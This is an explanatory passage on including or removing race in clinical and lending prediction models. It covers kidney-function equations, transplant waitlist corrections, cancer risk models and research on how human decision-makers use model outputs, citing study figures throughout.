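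Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared three equations with direct measurements of kidney function in 4,050 people, 14.3% of whom were Black. The table gives the median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size:

| Equation using creatinine | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
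| With race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Same equation without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The second equation is an averaged model that gives all the weight to non-Black patients, and the third is a blind model. Refitting spreads the error over both groups but doesn't reduce the difference between their errors, which was about 7.6 units for both race-free equations, compared with 3.2 for the one with race. When Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black participants in the data used for fitting, each group's error changed but the difference did not. All three equations came within 30% of the measured value for at least 85% of people in each group, so these biases are small compared with the uncertainty about any one patient.

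Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free equation more accurate and brought the two groups' errors closer together. A later meta-analysis, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, found that equations using both markers had the same average error, 1.8 units, in Black and non-Black participants, though the figure for Black participants was very uncertain. Cystatin C works like the strong evidence in the surgery example, where a high likelihood ratio makes the prior nearly irrelevant.

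Whether an error does harm depends on the decision. An estimate of kidney function that is too low gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce a dose of chemotherapy. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients and ten cancer drugs. Removing the race term increased the number who would have been ineligible or needed a different dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient*, however, reports minimal changes in dosing and eligibility for diabetes drugs among 300 Black patients. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* also found that the new equation hardly changed who counted as having kidney disease among 21,617 adults in Amsterdam.

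### What happened on the transplant list

On 27 July 2022, the American transplant network barred equations that include race, according to Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*. From 5 January 2023, it also required hospitals to restore waiting time to Black candidates whom those equations had delayed.

HealthDay (2026) reports on a study of 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received credit for extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. This is a large gain, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the average wait at three to five years. When the policy took effect, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate among everyone else did not change significantly. Both rates then fell slowly by the same amount each month,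 so the relative gain did not shrink.

The study compared trends before and after the policy, so something else that happened at the same time could have contributed to the rise. It also measured the effect of compensating people for past delays, which is separate from which equation is most accurate. Transplant centres differed in how consistently they used the correction, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*.

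The most accurate equation may not produce the most equal access. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* reports that the race-free equation with creatinine alone might reduce racial differences in early waiting time the most, while the equation that adds cystatin C still left a difference. An earlier study by the same lead researcher, Ku, suggested letting Black patients join the waiting list at a slightly higher level of kidney function. With this separate cut-off, doctors could use the more accurate equation and still correct for unequal access.

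### Cancer predictions without race

In cancer screening, a higher risk score usually brings more care, so removing race from a model can deprive Black patients of care they need. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, tested this with records of 931,186 American women. Among those screened every year, the model without race predicted only 61% as many advanced cancers as Black women developed, and 128% as many as Asian women developed. The original model classed 75.3% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer as being at intermediate or high risk, while the model without race classed only 47.5% of them that way.

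Removing race did not make the model worse at ranking Black women by risk. A standard measure of ranking, in which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.653 with race and 0.656 without it. Removing race lowered nearly all their scores. The model with race put 58.5% of Black women in the higher risk categories, compared with 24.1% for the model without it, so it also gave more false alarms. These could lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies.

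Khor and her team found a more mixed picture when they predicted whether colorectal cancer would return after surgery. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, used the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California. The model without race was poorly calibrated for Black patients, with risks too high for the safest of them and too low for those in most danger. Adding race largely fixed this. At a cut-off of 5% risk, it also changed whose recurrences the model missed:

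| Share of recurrences missed | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Black patients | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Hispanic patients | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander patients | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| All patients | 7.2% | 7.3% |

Including race in the model shifted missed recurrences from minority patients to white patients without reducing the total. It also raised false alarms for the minority groups, from 64.4% to 81.9% among Asian and Pacific Islander patients whose cancer did not return. Only about 60 patients in that group had a recurrence within three years, so the fall in missed recurrences from 10.0% to 1.6% represents about five people. The model without race was slightly better for Black and white patients on a measure that weighs the benefit of catching recurrences against the harm of false alarms.

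Race can also improve a prediction without any biological difference between groups. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied 77,836 adults, 69.1% of them Black, most of whom joined the study through community health centres in the southeastern United States. Black participants had more colorectal cancer than white participants but were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%). A recorded family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 for white participants but made no difference for Black participants.

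A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, and in Zink and colleagues' model that figure was 1.26. The model counted the lack of a recorded family history as a sign of lower risk for Black participants, though often nobody had asked or the patient didn't know. Including race allowed family history to have a different weight in each group, and the share of Black people in the riskier half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The model's overall ranking measure improved only from 0.606 to 0.613, so the main benefit was better calibration.

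Better records would solve this problem, but averaging over race would not, because an averaged model also gives a family history the same effect for everyone. A clinic that asked every patient carefully about their relatives might need the race adjustment less, although Zink and colleagues could not show that unequal records explained the whole difference. They also warn that an adjustment can make matters worse if the outcome itself is badly measured, as it was in the hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness.

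### When a person makes the final decision

A doctor or loan officer often sees the person as well as the model's prediction, so the decision can still depend on the person's group even when the model is blind to it. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) worked out what happens if the decision-maker already exaggerates the difference between groups.

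Suppose a loan officer believes that, among customers with the same job history, the second group's default rate is 20 points higher than the first's. The true difference is 10. A blind model corrects the officer's idea of the overall rate but provides no information about the difference, so the officer's estimates stay 20 points apart. A model with the label provides separate rates, and the officer's new gap is

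gap = w × believed gap + (1 − w) × true gap

where w is the weight that the officer still gives to the old belief. With w at a quarter, the gap falls to 12.5 points, and it approaches 10 as the model's data grow and w shrinks. If the computer made the decisions alone, the order would be reversed, with a gap of zero for the blind model and 10 for the other. Gillis and colleagues proved that the label reduces both the gap and the error in large samples whenever the decision-maker overestimates a real difference. The result does not apply to someone whose belief no evidence could change.

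In one experiment, 1,241 people made 14,248 guesses about how well others had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with the average score of similar people. For some participants, that average combined men and women, and for others it covered only the test-taker's own sex. Women had done slightly better than men, but participants who saw combined averages guessed that women had done worse. Those who saw separate averages rated the sexes about equally.

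Gillis and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and the details fit the theory less well than the main result does. The women in the original test were less likely than the men to have a degree, and participants seem to have misjudged how education related to women's scores. Participants given combined averages rated men and women of similar age and education about the same. Separate averages led participants to rate these women higher than the men, and brought the guesses closer to the true scores.
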